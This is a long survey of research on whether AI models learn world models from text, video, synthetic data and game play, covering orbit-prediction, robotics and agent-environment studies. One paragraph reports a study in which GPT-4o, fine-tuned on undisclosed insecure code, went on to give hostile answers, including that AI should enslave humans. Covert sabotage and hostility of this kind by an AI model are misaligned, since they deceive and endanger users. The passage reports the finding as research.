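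How closely vision and language models agree depends on how many images they can choose from. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million captioned images, and the score for one vision-language pair fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, the nearest match to a photograph of a car may be any other car. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so searching more images doesn't by itself explain the fall.

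On another set of images, more detailed captions increased the agreement between vision and language models, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Agreement was then 51% to 58% of that between vision models, by a measure that compares all the distances between images. Koepke and colleagues conclude that images and text lead to the same broad categories but different arrangements within them.

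Researchers have found that recent language models no longer agree more with vision models as their scores on reasoning and knowledge tests rise. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) attributes this partly to Wikipedia's short, noisy captions. With careful human descriptions, the correlation between a language model's MMLU score and its agreement with a vision model was 0.66, compared with 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions. Cutting the careful descriptions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59. But agreement did not significantly predict scores on school mathematics problems. On the better captions, vision and language models shared about three in ten nearest neighbours, while models of the same kind shared about five in ten.

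*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) is more favourable to the hypothesis. It allowed for several captions per image and several images per caption, and found that vision and language models share distinctions that match human judgements. The training method may matter too. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that its text model of 109 million weights aligned more closely with vision models than language models 660 times its size did. If so, next-token prediction misses some of what models can learn from text.

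Together these results show that text contains a good deal of information about the visible world. This is not very surprising, because people who can see wrote the captions and most of the other text. The results are much weaker evidence about hidden processes. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes a modest reading of the hypothesis, that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their observations, from the stronger claim that they are recovering reality itself. It argues that the stronger claim needs a further test of what a representation is about. Two models can also converge because they have learned the same shortcut.

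### What a capable agent must contain

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to reach many different goals must have learned to predict its environment. The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules, in which the agent has at least two actions, sees the whole state, and can get from any state to any other.

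The agent must also be competent. A goal may consist of up to $n$ steps in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Let $P$ be the probability that an action in one state leads to another particular state. Someone who knows only how the agent chooses can then calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ with

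$$|\hat{P}-P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the proof, the agent is given pairs of incompatible goals and chooses which one to pursue. For example, suppose a robot has to push a stiff door ten times, and can aim for it to open either more than $r$ times or at most $r$ times. If the robot chooses "more than $r$" for every $r$ up to 6, and "at most $r$" from 7 upwards, its choices imply that a push works about 70% of the time.

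If a push works half the time, $n$ is 51 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11. With goals a hundred times as long, it is at most about 0.01. For rare events, the error can be larger relative to the true probability. If the push works 1% of the time, the first agent's estimate could be off by 0.021, about twice the true value, so an agent can be competent without having learned much about rare outcomes.

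In a small experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model from the trained agents' choices, even though the agents failed completely at some goals and so broke the theorem's assumption of competence. The theorem doesn't cover agents that see only part of their environment, as any robot does. It also doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results, because such an agent can act perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

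The theorem holds however the agent was trained, so it gives no reason to choose text, video or trial and error over the others. If training on text alone produced an agent this capable, that agent would contain a world model, but the proof doesn't imply that training on text would produce such an agent.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A better test of recovery uses a record whose hidden process the experimenters know. LeCun's astronomers predicted the planets from observation alone, and Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a Transformer doing the same would learn why planets move as they do. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict them. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force

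$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover.

The team simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a Transformer with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position on new solar systems. The team then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet instead. If it had represented the orbits through Newton's mechanics, it should have needed only a few examples to learn this.

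For our own solar system, the team gave the model the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces from about 10,000 solar systems and searched for a short formula that fitted its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas left out distance. The same search on a simpler model that received the true masses, positions and velocities found Newton's law every time.

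That comparison is not quite fair to the Transformer, which saw only positions. A planet's mass barely affects its own orbit, so the positions contained almost no information about mass, which is one of the quantities in the formula. The team partly allowed for this by including the force at two points of each test orbit in the training data. The test on our solar system avoids the problem because the team rescaled the forces on each planet so that mass made no difference. The model still did badly on that test, although it needed only the direction and relative distance of the sun.

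In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained models to predict moves in the board game Othello, then trained them to draw the board that a series of moves had produced. The models often drew a wrong board that had the same legal next moves as the right one. This suggests that they had learned which moves could come next, as prediction required, but little else about the position.

### The same orbits, with a different learner

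Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. At the start of training, the model had no information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001, and it learned only a blurred map of space. In smaller tests, Liu and colleagues found that when they doubled the number of bins, models needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

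They therefore gave the model coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also varied how many past positions the model could use. To find out what it represented internally, they measured how well a weighted sum of its activations could reproduce the forces or the dimensions of the ellipse, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Positions the model could see | Forces | Ellipse |
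|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A model given 100 of a planet's past positions fitted an ellipse, as Kepler had. Two positions were too few to fit an ellipse, so a model given only two had to compute the acceleration, as in Newton's account. The same kind of record led to either description, depending on the learner. Training for accurate prediction wouldn't have selected Newton's description, because the model given 100 positions made smaller errors.

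This supports the view that the fault can lie in the learning method, but it doesn't yet show how to discover unknown laws. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs no more, and they knew which forces to look for inside the model. They speculate that a model that computes forces will perform better in situations unlike its training data.

### Physical laws in generated video

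Video might be a richer record than a list of coordinates, since it shows objects colliding and falling. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simulated scenes that obeyed exact physical laws. Each generator received the first few frames of a scene and had to produce the rest. In the simplest scenes, a ball rolled at constant speed, two balls collided, or a ball fell in a curve. Other scenes combined a red ball with four kinds of object chosen from eight, such as bars and jars.

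| Test cases | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Nothing beyond values inside the training ranges | Nearly perfect motion, improving with more data and larger models |
| Recombined | The combination of objects | Videos that broke physical laws fell from 67% to 10% as training combinations rose from 6 to 60 |
| Unfamiliar | Sizes or speeds outside the training ranges | Errors about ten times as large, with little gain from more data or larger models |

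The failures in unfamiliar cases suggest that the generators copied similar training examples. The team trained one generator on fast balls moving in both directions, then gave it opening frames of a slow ball moving to the right. The ball sometimes reversed direction after those frames, although the generator only had to learn that a rolling ball keeps going. The team trained other generators on balls of one colour and squares of another. When given a ball in the squares' colour, these generators turned it into a square.

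The results on recombined cases are the most encouraging for training on a broad record, but the 60 training combinations cover most of the 70 ways to choose four objects from eight. The narrow ranges in training may also partly explain the poor results on unfamiliar cases. In Goddard and colleagues' experiments, models failed outside a narrow training region but succeeded once the region was wide enough. Commercial video generators have improved greatly since 2024, but outsiders don't know exactly what footage they were trained on, so they can't be sure which cases are unfamiliar to the models.

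### From a million hours of video to a robot arm

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes models that learn how scenes usually unfold from models that predict how an environment responds to an action. Researchers at Meta trained V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, in two stages that correspond to this distinction. The model first learned from more than a million hours of internet video with no record of motor commands. The researchers then trained an additional network on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings that included the arm's movements.

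The team tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the robot data. The system received a picture of the desired result, predicted the outcomes of many possible movements, and chose the one expected to bring the scene closest to the picture. The team compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate robot demonstrations. The table gives average success rates across the two laboratories.

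| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

For the last two tasks, the system also received pictures of the intermediate steps, which may be why it did better on them than on grasping alone. Each laboratory ran only ten trials of each task, so 80% means 16 successes out of 20, and the true rate could be from about 58% to 92%. The researchers also had to try several camera positions to find one that worked well. V-JEPA 2.1, the 2026 successor, reportedly raised the success rate for grasping by 20 percentage points after changes that made the model's representation of each frame more detailed.

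After watching a million hours of video, V-JEPA 2 evidently had little left to learn from the robot data, at least for simple movements. This counts against the strongest version of the claim that a learner has to act, since the system acquired most of its knowledge of scenes by observation. But it still needed some recorded actions before it could control anything. The comparison with Octo can't show how much the video contributed, because the two systems also choose actions differently. Octo imitates demonstrations, while V-JEPA 2 plans by prediction. A cup on a new table is also closer, in Kang's terms, to a new combination of familiar elements than to an unfamiliar case.

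Models have also had mixed results on tests of physical intuition. In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues tested the original V-JEPA on pairs of videos in which one broke a basic physical law, for example by showing an object vanish behind a screen. On one benchmark, the model's prediction errors were larger for the impossible video in 98% of pairs. On IntPhys 2, a later benchmark with more complex scenes, most of the models its developers tested did no better than chance, while people were almost always right.

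### Experiments that could tell recovery from regularity

More accurate predictions of the same kind of record won't show whether a model has recovered the law of gravity or only fitted ellipses, because the law and the ellipses predict ordinary orbits equally well. They give different predictions when a second star passes close to the planet, because a model that had recovered the law could add that star's pull to the first, while a fitted ellipse doesn't account for it. An experimenter could train models on planets orbiting single stars, show them the first few positions in a system with two stars, and compare their predictions. A model that had recovered the law should remain accurate as the second star comes closer, while one that had only fitted ellipses should get worse.

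Developers could do for video what Mayilvahanan and colleagues did for drawings, by training one copy of V-JEPA 2 on all the footage and another on the same number of hours without pouring liquid. They would then train both copies on the same robot recordings, also without pouring, and test how well each could control a robot filling a glass. If the second copy did nearly as well as the first, it must have learned from other kinds of motion how liquids pour.

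## Whether the data need to come from the world at all

Removing every pouring scene from a video collection still leaves a record of the world, but some researchers have trained networks on data that record nothing, such as patterns on a simulated grid, made-up tables or the output of random computer programs. Others have trained language models on very simple games and reported higher scores in mathematics. These results are a problem for the view that general ability depends on a broad sample of the world.

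### Grid patterns before text

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, suggest that language models benefit more from the structure of text than from its meaning. They tested this by training models on cellular automata first. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, each according to its own state and those of its neighbours. In Conway's Game of Life, the best-known example, each cell is either alive or dead. Lee and colleagues used 12-by-12 grids with ten possible states per cell. They made a new rule for each training sequence by giving random weights to a tiny neural network that computes a cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours.

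Each grid consists of 36 two-by-two patches, and each of the 10,000 possible patches has its own token. A Transformer predicts the patches one after another, as a language model predicts words. Each sequence holds about 54 successive grids and follows a new rule, so the model can predict well only by working out the rule from the earlier grids.

After training the network on 164 million of these tokens, the team discarded the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back. They then trained the rest of the network in the usual way on web text, mathematics or code. They measured the results by perplexity, which is $2^L$ for a loss of $L$ bits per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

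Models that started with automata usually finished with a perplexity 4% to 6% lower than models that started from random weights. They also reached the other models' final perplexity with 1.3 to 1.6 times fewer tokens. A 6% drop is only about 0.09 bits per token, but the automata made up less than 0.2% of the training data for the largest model, which had 3 billion weights.

Lee and colleagues also tried starting with web text instead of automata. The same number of text tokens helped less, and even compared with ten times as many (1.6 billion), the automata led to a perplexity 5% lower. But the models in that test then trained on about 9 billion tokens of web text, so the automata added something new where the extra text added more of the same. The comparison therefore doesn't suggest that automata could replace the 9 billion tokens.

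The effect on reasoning tests was uneven. The share of school mathematics problems that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On BigBench-Lite, a mixed set of tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. On a programming test the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Sorting, brackets and stacks

Even simpler data can help. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) used short sequences that a few lines of code can produce, such as lists to sort, lists with duplicates to remove, and balanced brackets. A model trained first on 2.1 million tokens of these sequences needed 45% less web text to reach the same loss as a model trained on 655 million tokens of web text alone, or about 140 fewer tokens of text for each artificial token. The reduction was 33% for code and 14% for mathematics. Adding more artificial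 data didn't reliably improve the results.

Jiang and colleagues found evidence in small networks that early training on artificial sequences does more than put the weights into a convenient range. The benefit disappeared when they shuffled each sequence, which kept its tokens but destroyed its pattern. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer also removed most of it. The networks had evidently learned something specific from the patterns.

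The two teams disagree about where the network stores this knowledge. Lee and colleagues trace most of the benefit to the attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens. After training on automata, these layers had 22 times as many components that detect earlier matches as the same layers in an untrained network. Such components can find an earlier case and copy what followed, much like the copying Nguyen and Reddy studied. Jiang and colleagues also found that attention mattered more for pure code, but that the other main kind of layer mattered more for ordinary language.

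Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, looked for benefits that perplexity doesn't measure. Their artificial task was to track a stack, a pile from which the most recently added item is always removed first. After "add A, add B, remove, add C", the stack holds A and C. Small language models that started with this task and then trained normally were better at questions that require a chain of facts, such as finding a film director's birthplace by first identifying the director. Scores on one set of these questions rose by 3.9 points out of 100, although the models were no better at predicting text. The models did not improve consistently on questions that compare two separate facts.

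Changing the artificial task slightly, so that the program removed the oldest item instead of the newest, made the models do worse on the questions than models with no artificial training. Stack training helped most when it came at the start, less in the middle of the text training, and not at all afterwards. The early benefit lasted through 2.7 billion tokens of text, but the largest model had only 360 million weights, and the benefit may not last in frontier models, which are trained on trillions of tokens.

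These experiments weaken the claim that useful structure has to come from experience of the world, but the data still have to be chosen for a purpose. Lee and colleagues found that training on data from fairly simple automata worked best before training on code, while more complex automata worked best before web text. This roughly matches how far each kind of data can be compressed. They could only discover this by testing on real code and text.

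The importance of timing also suggests that the artificial data give the model a better starting point, which is as much a change to the learning method as to the data. Jiang and colleagues speculate that developers might be able to calculate suitable starting weights directly and skip the artificial data.

In all three studies, the models that handled language did so only after training on far more ordinary text than synthetic data. A model trained only on grids or stacks has not learned any words. Lee and colleagues hope eventually to pretrain entirely on synthetic data and add meaning from a small, carefully chosen body of text, but their experiments are far from that.

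### Systems trained only on invented data

Some systems train on no real data. TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2022, fills in a missing column of a table, such as which patients in a hospital's records have a disease. The version they published in 2025 trained on about 130 million invented tables. A program made each one by drawing a random network of causes and effects, passing random numbers through it, and using some of the results as columns. A user gives the trained Transformer a real table in which some rows have answers, and it predicts the rest without changing its weights. On real tables of up to 10,000 rows, it made better predictions in seconds than standard methods did after hours of tuning.

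Training on invented tables leads the network towards this formula:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{\phi} p(y \mid x, \phi)\; p(\phi \mid D)$$

Here $x$ is a new row, $y$ is its missing answer and $D$ is the set of rows with known answers. Each $\phi$ is a process the generator might use to make a table. The prediction averages over all these processes, giving more weight to those that fit the known rows and those the generator uses often.

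The model gives no weight to a process that the generator never uses, however well that process fits. The invented data must therefore cover the right process, but they can do so without being representative. Suppose the process behind the hospital's table is a million times rarer among the invented tables than a rival process, which puts it about 20 bits behind. If each known row favours the right process by a tenth of a bit, 200 rows are enough to make up the difference.

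TabPFN still depends on the world in two ways. The known rows come from real patients, and the designers used their knowledge of real tables to build features such as missing values and categories into the generator. TabPFN also works only on tables, and it can find that a column predicts disease without any information about what blood pressure is. Invented tables are also not the best possible training data, because in 2025 researchers produced an improved version, Real-TabPFN, by training TabPFN further on a small collection of real tables.

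In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a much wider generator, training networks on the output of random computer programs. The idea comes from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who proposed in the 1960s predicting a sequence by considering every program that could have produced it and weighting each program of $\ell$ bits by $2^{-\ell}$. If the right program is $\ell$ bits long, this ideal predictor's total loss over the sequence would be at most about $\ell$ bits more than that of a predictor that knew the program from the start. No computer can carry out the full calculation, so the team trained networks to approximate it. Larger networks did better, and some of what they learned carried over to other artificial sequences.

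Random programs can in principle produce every computable pattern, but a sample of them will include very few complicated ones. A particular program of 100 bits turns up about once in $10^{30}$ random draws, so a network would have to generalise to it from shorter programs. The limit of $\ell$ bits also helps little with facts, because any program that prints an encyclopaedia must contain the information in it. A predictor that starts without those facts therefore has to learn nearly all of them as it reads.

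### Simulations that vary more than reality

Robotics researchers use invented data in a method called domain randomisation. A simulation never matches reality exactly, and a robot trained in one may depend on details that are wrong. Developers therefore vary the simulation's friction, weights, lighting and colours so widely that the real world should fall within the range. In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a network only on simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

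OpenAI used a version of this method in 2019 to train a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. The training program widened the ranges whenever the simulated hand was doing well. The real hand then completed 60% of moderately difficult scrambles and 20% of the hardest ones. The network had learned only to handle the cube, and an ordinary program calculated which faces to turn.

The training data for such a robot don't match the world's proportions, since most of the simulated rooms and cubes don't resemble real ones. The data only have to cover the real conditions, but that is hard. If a simulation has 20 uncertain properties, and each range independently has a 95% chance of including the true value, the chance that all of them do is only about 36%. Wider ranges improve those odds but make the task harder to learn. The designers must also know which properties to vary. If they leave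 out the way a cable stretches, no setting of the other properties will supply it. The simulator's equations of motion come from centuries of observing real objects, so the robot benefits from data about the world without training on them directly.

### Language models that play simple games

A Go program that learns from scratch can only play Go, but a language model seems to learn skills from games that it can use elsewhere. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play three games against themselves: noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation over resources, and Kuhn poker, which uses a deck of three cards. At each turn the model wrote out its reasoning and then chose a move. The only reward was the result of the game. The team then tested the models on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and compared them with copies trained to imitate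 a larger model's play in 25,000 games.

| Starting model | Average score before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The largest gain, 10.5 percentage points, came from games that contain no algebra or geometry. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4, although the game has only 12 situations in which a player must choose.

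*Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) did something similar with a model that reads images as well as text, training it on the arcade game Snake and a puzzle about rotated objects. On three sets of mathematics questions with pictures, the model reportedly improved more than one trained on mathematics problems. It also nearly doubled its total score on seven Atari games it hadn't practised, but about 70% of that increase came from *Ms. Pacman*, and its score on *Breakout* fell from 9 to 0.

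Some of what the model learned may have come from GPT-4o, which was trained on a great deal of text, rather than from the games. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o write mathematical advice for the Snake instructions used in training, such as to find the nearest apple by counting the steps across and up. They report that these instructions mattered for the improvement in mathematics.

### What the models could already do

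In both studies, the models played the games after broad pretraining. The language models in *SPIRAL* had already been trained on large amounts of mathematics, so self-play might have taught them new ways to reason or only made them better at using what they had already learned.

To look for signs of new reasoning in the models' written work, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label 290 games and about 47,000 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but 28% of solutions. Both habits became more common during training. These increases are consistent with the model carrying habits over from games to mathematics, but they would also happen if the training simply encouraged it to write out its reasoning more fully.

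The scores in the table point towards the second explanation. The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two models that had already received further training gained 2.0 and 1.4. DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B may have had less room to improve, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the lowest starting score of all. It should have gained more if the games taught a method of reasoning that it lacked.

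Qwen models also seem unusually easy to improve. In a 2025 study by Rulin Shao and colleagues, one Qwen model gained about 21 points on a mathematics test after reinforcement learning that rewarded answers at random, compared with about 29 points when the rewards were correct. Llama models gained little from random rewards. Liu and colleagues partly ruled out this explanation for their own results. When they trained a model against an opponent that moved at random, its reasoning got worse, and training against a fixed opponent brought smaller gains than self-play. Because the results varied with the quality of the opponent, some of the gain depended on playing the games well.

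Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a better control in *GAMESMITH*. They collected written reasoning from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as it played games or solved other problems. They then trained smaller models to imitate this reasoning, using the same amount of text in each case. The table gives the smaller models' average scores on 13 reasoning tests.

| What the smaller model imitated | Qwen3-4B-Base | Mistral-Nemo |
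|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.5 | 43.1 |
| Moves in games, without the reasoning | 28.8 | 8.4 |
| Reasoning in the three *SPIRAL* games | 60.6 | 42.7 |
| Reasoning in 29 families of games | 62.5 | 47.9 |
| Reasoning on logic, tracking and mathematics problems | 60.8 | 53.7 |

Qwen3-4B-Base gained almost exactly as much from reasoning about poker and noughts and crosses as from reasoning about mathematics and logic, which suggests that most of the benefit came from imitating the larger model's way of reasoning. The moves-only control is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it also trained the models to answer without thinking first. Most of the gain took only about 1,000 recorded sequences of play, which is very few for learning a new ability from nothing. Mistral-Nemo, however, gained nothing from the three *SPIRAL* games and a lot from the ordinary problems.

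After this imitation, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Base play the new games against itself, which raised its score from 62.5 to 64.9. So self-play accounted for 2.4 of the 19.4 points it gained overall.

In *STRATAGEM*, another follow-up, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried to reward only reasoning that might be useful outside the games. They point out that a model can win at poker by learning that a king beats a queen, which doesn't help with algebra. They had GPT-4 rate the reasoning in each game for how abstract and well developed it was, and adjusted the reward accordingly. The resulting model beat their own rerun of *SPIRAL* on eight of nine tests. But the standard of good reasoning GPT-4 applied came from outside the games, and some of the tests were small. On one set of 40 competition problems, the *SPIRAL* model scored 45% and the untrained model 50%, a difference of two problems.

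Some of what the models learn carries over between games. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that training on the results of searching ahead in games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate in unfamiliar games from 15% to 45%, and that transfer varied with the model and its settings.

Giving the models many attempts at each question would be a more direct test. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts before it plays any games, it has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100. If the games only made the model more reliable, its score on the first attempt would rise, but it would solve few additional problems within 100 attempts. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared base models with models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. They found that with enough attempts, the base models solved at least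 as many problems as the trained ones. A similar result for games would suggest that the broad pretraining had supplied the ability and the games had helped the model use it more reliably.

Narrow further training can also bring out behaviour that nobody wanted, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with insecure code and didn't mention the flaw. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. So the model seems to have learned more about the kind of assistant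 that would secretly sabotage code than about code itself. Researchers at OpenAI later found an internal pattern that helped produce this behaviour, and it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining data.

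## How many environments an agent or robot must train in

Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on one narrow task, and unwanted behavior carried over to other tasks. Developers who want useful skills to carry over usually train a system in more environments, hoping that after enough of them it will cope with a new one. How many it needs depends on what changes between environments. A robot that can already load a dishwasher has less to learn when it moves to a new kitchen than when it has to iron a shirt.

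### New levels and new games

In a classic 2020 study, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI measured how the number of levels an agent trains on affects its performance on new levels of the same game. They used Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games whose levels are generated by a program, and trained each agent on between 100 and 100,000 levels of one game for 200 million steps. Until then, researchers had mostly tested game-playing agents on the same levels used in training.

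Agents trained on 100 levels did well on those levels but much worse on new ones. They typically needed 500 to 1,000 levels to generalise usefully. The gap kept shrinking as levels were added, and in some games closing it took as many as 10,000. In many games, agents trained on the larger sets also did better on their own training levels. This is surprising, because 200 million training steps allow two million steps per level with 100 levels but only 2,000 with 100,000. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the easier levels in a large set prepare an agent for the harder ones, which requires skills to carry over between levels.

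Each agent learned a single game, so even training on 100,000 levels didn't teach it to play the other 15. DeepMind went further in 2021 with XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a program generates the goals as well as the terrain. The final agents had practised 3.4 million tasks, drawn from about 700,000 games, and could make progress in games they hadn't seen, such as hide and seek. They had the same body and controls in every game.

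### Trajectories, tasks and worlds

A large number of "environments" can therefore mean several things. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, separate three ways of giving an agent more experience. Take an agent that manages meetings in a firm's calendar software:

- More trajectories are more recorded attempts at the same jobs, such as booking a room.
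- More tasks are new goals in the same software, such as finding a time that suits people in four countries.
- More environments are programs with different commands, different error messages or different rules about who may change a booking.

What matters for the third is how the world behaves towards the agent. Zhang and colleagues describe this by

$$P(o', y \mid h, a)$$

which is the probability that the agent next observes $o'$ and receives feedback $y$, given the history $h$ of the interaction so far and its latest action $a$. If two programs give the same probabilities for every history and action, the agent can't tell them apart, however different their code is. A developer who generates a thousand calendar programs that differ only in name has made one environment.

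By this definition, a new Procgen level is a new task in the same world, since only the starting layout changes. Zhang and colleagues argue that training on more trajectories and tasks mainly improves an agent within fixed rules, and that only practice under different rules prepares it for new ones. They make this argument in a position paper, so the evidence for it has to come from other work.

### From one puzzle to 256

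In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to the Procgen experiment for language models. They wrote 400 environments, small programs that each generate one kind of problem, such as sorting a list or filling in a Sudoku grid, and check the answers. They set aside 50 environments for testing, with 50 problems from each, and trained four language models on sets of different sizes. The smallest set contained only multiplication, the next added division, sorting and a number game, and the larger sets had 16 and 256 environments.

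For all four models, accuracy on the 50 unseen environments rose with each larger set of training environments. The multiplication program can produce unlimited new problems, so the models trained on it never ran out of data, but they lacked variety. Every run used the same training set-up, so a model with 256 environments had far less practice in each.

The environments also became harder as the model improved. When a model solved 90% of the problems at the hardest current level, the program added a harder one. This matters because the model makes 16 attempts at each problem and learns by comparing the better attempts with the worse. If each attempt simply passes or fails with probability $p$ of passing, the chance that the 16 results differ is

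$$1-p^{16}-(1-p)^{16}$$

This is almost 100% when $p$ is a half, but only 15% when $p$ is 0.99, so a model learns little from problems it has nearly mastered. Zeng and colleagues found that models trained in all 256 environments did worse with a fixed range of difficulty than with adjustable difficulty, even though the fixed range included every level that the adjustable programs had reached. Adding environments without controlling their difficulty would lose part of the benefit.

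It is less clear how new the 50 test environments were. The researchers chose them at random from their own collection, and some have close relatives in the largest training set, which has 256 environments. The test environments "SkyscraperPuzzle" and "CountdownClose" resemble "SkyscraperSumPuzzle" and "CountdownEqual" in that set. Neither of those relatives is in the training sets of 16 or fewer, so some of the gain from 16 to 256 may come from better coverage of the test environments. All 400 environments have the same basic form, in which the model reads a problem and writes an answer, so in the terms of Zhang and colleagues they are closer to 400 kinds of task than to 400 worlds.

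Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the training helped with less similar material. They took a small model that its developers had trained on 136,000 problems until it stopped improving. Training it in all 400 environments raised its average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 percentage points. More training on the original problems raised the score by 0.49 points and used over three times as much computing power. Some of what the model learned from the puzzles therefore carried over to ordinary tests, but the gain was modest, and any new data might have helped a model that had stopped improving on its old problems.

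*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates variety from volume more cleanly by keeping the number of problems fixed. One copy of a model with 8 billion weights trained on 20,000 problems that required writing a program to fit some examples. Another copy trained on 5,000 of those problems and 5,000 of each of three other kinds: predicting a program's output, finding the input that produced a given output, and finding an input that made a program fail a test.

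The second copy did better on mathematics, which neither had practised. On programming tests it did slightly worse with one attempt but better with ten. This would be expected if concentrated practice sharpens one skill while varied practice leaves the model with more ways to approach a problem. Sancaktar and colleagues also compared training on 25,000 and 81,000 real programming problems, and the gains levelled off early with both.

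### When training in one world harms performance in others

These models wrote answers to problems. An agent that acts over many steps also has to learn which actions its environment allows and what each one does. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights in one of four such environments at a time and tested it in the other three. ALFWorld is a household described in text, WebShop is a simulated online shop, Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, and SciWorld is a text-based laboratory. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

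| Reinforcement learning in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

The model improved greatly wherever it trained, but all 12 scores in environments where it had not trained fell, some only slightly. Elsewhere, the paper gives a lower WebShop score, 17.8, for the model trained in ALFWorld. In a similar experiment with a different starting model, four of six scores in untrained environments fell. *SPIRAL*'s models, by contrast, improved at mathematics after playing three small games.

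Training in ALFWorld did the most harm, even though it resembles ordinary life more than Sokoban does. Liu and colleagues think two other properties matter: how much information the agent has to read at each step, and how long a plan it needs. Sokoban and SciWorld are fairly high on both. With only four environments, many other properties would fit the ranking equally well, so the researchers changed the first directly by adding irrelevant text, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent read in half the training runs of an environment.

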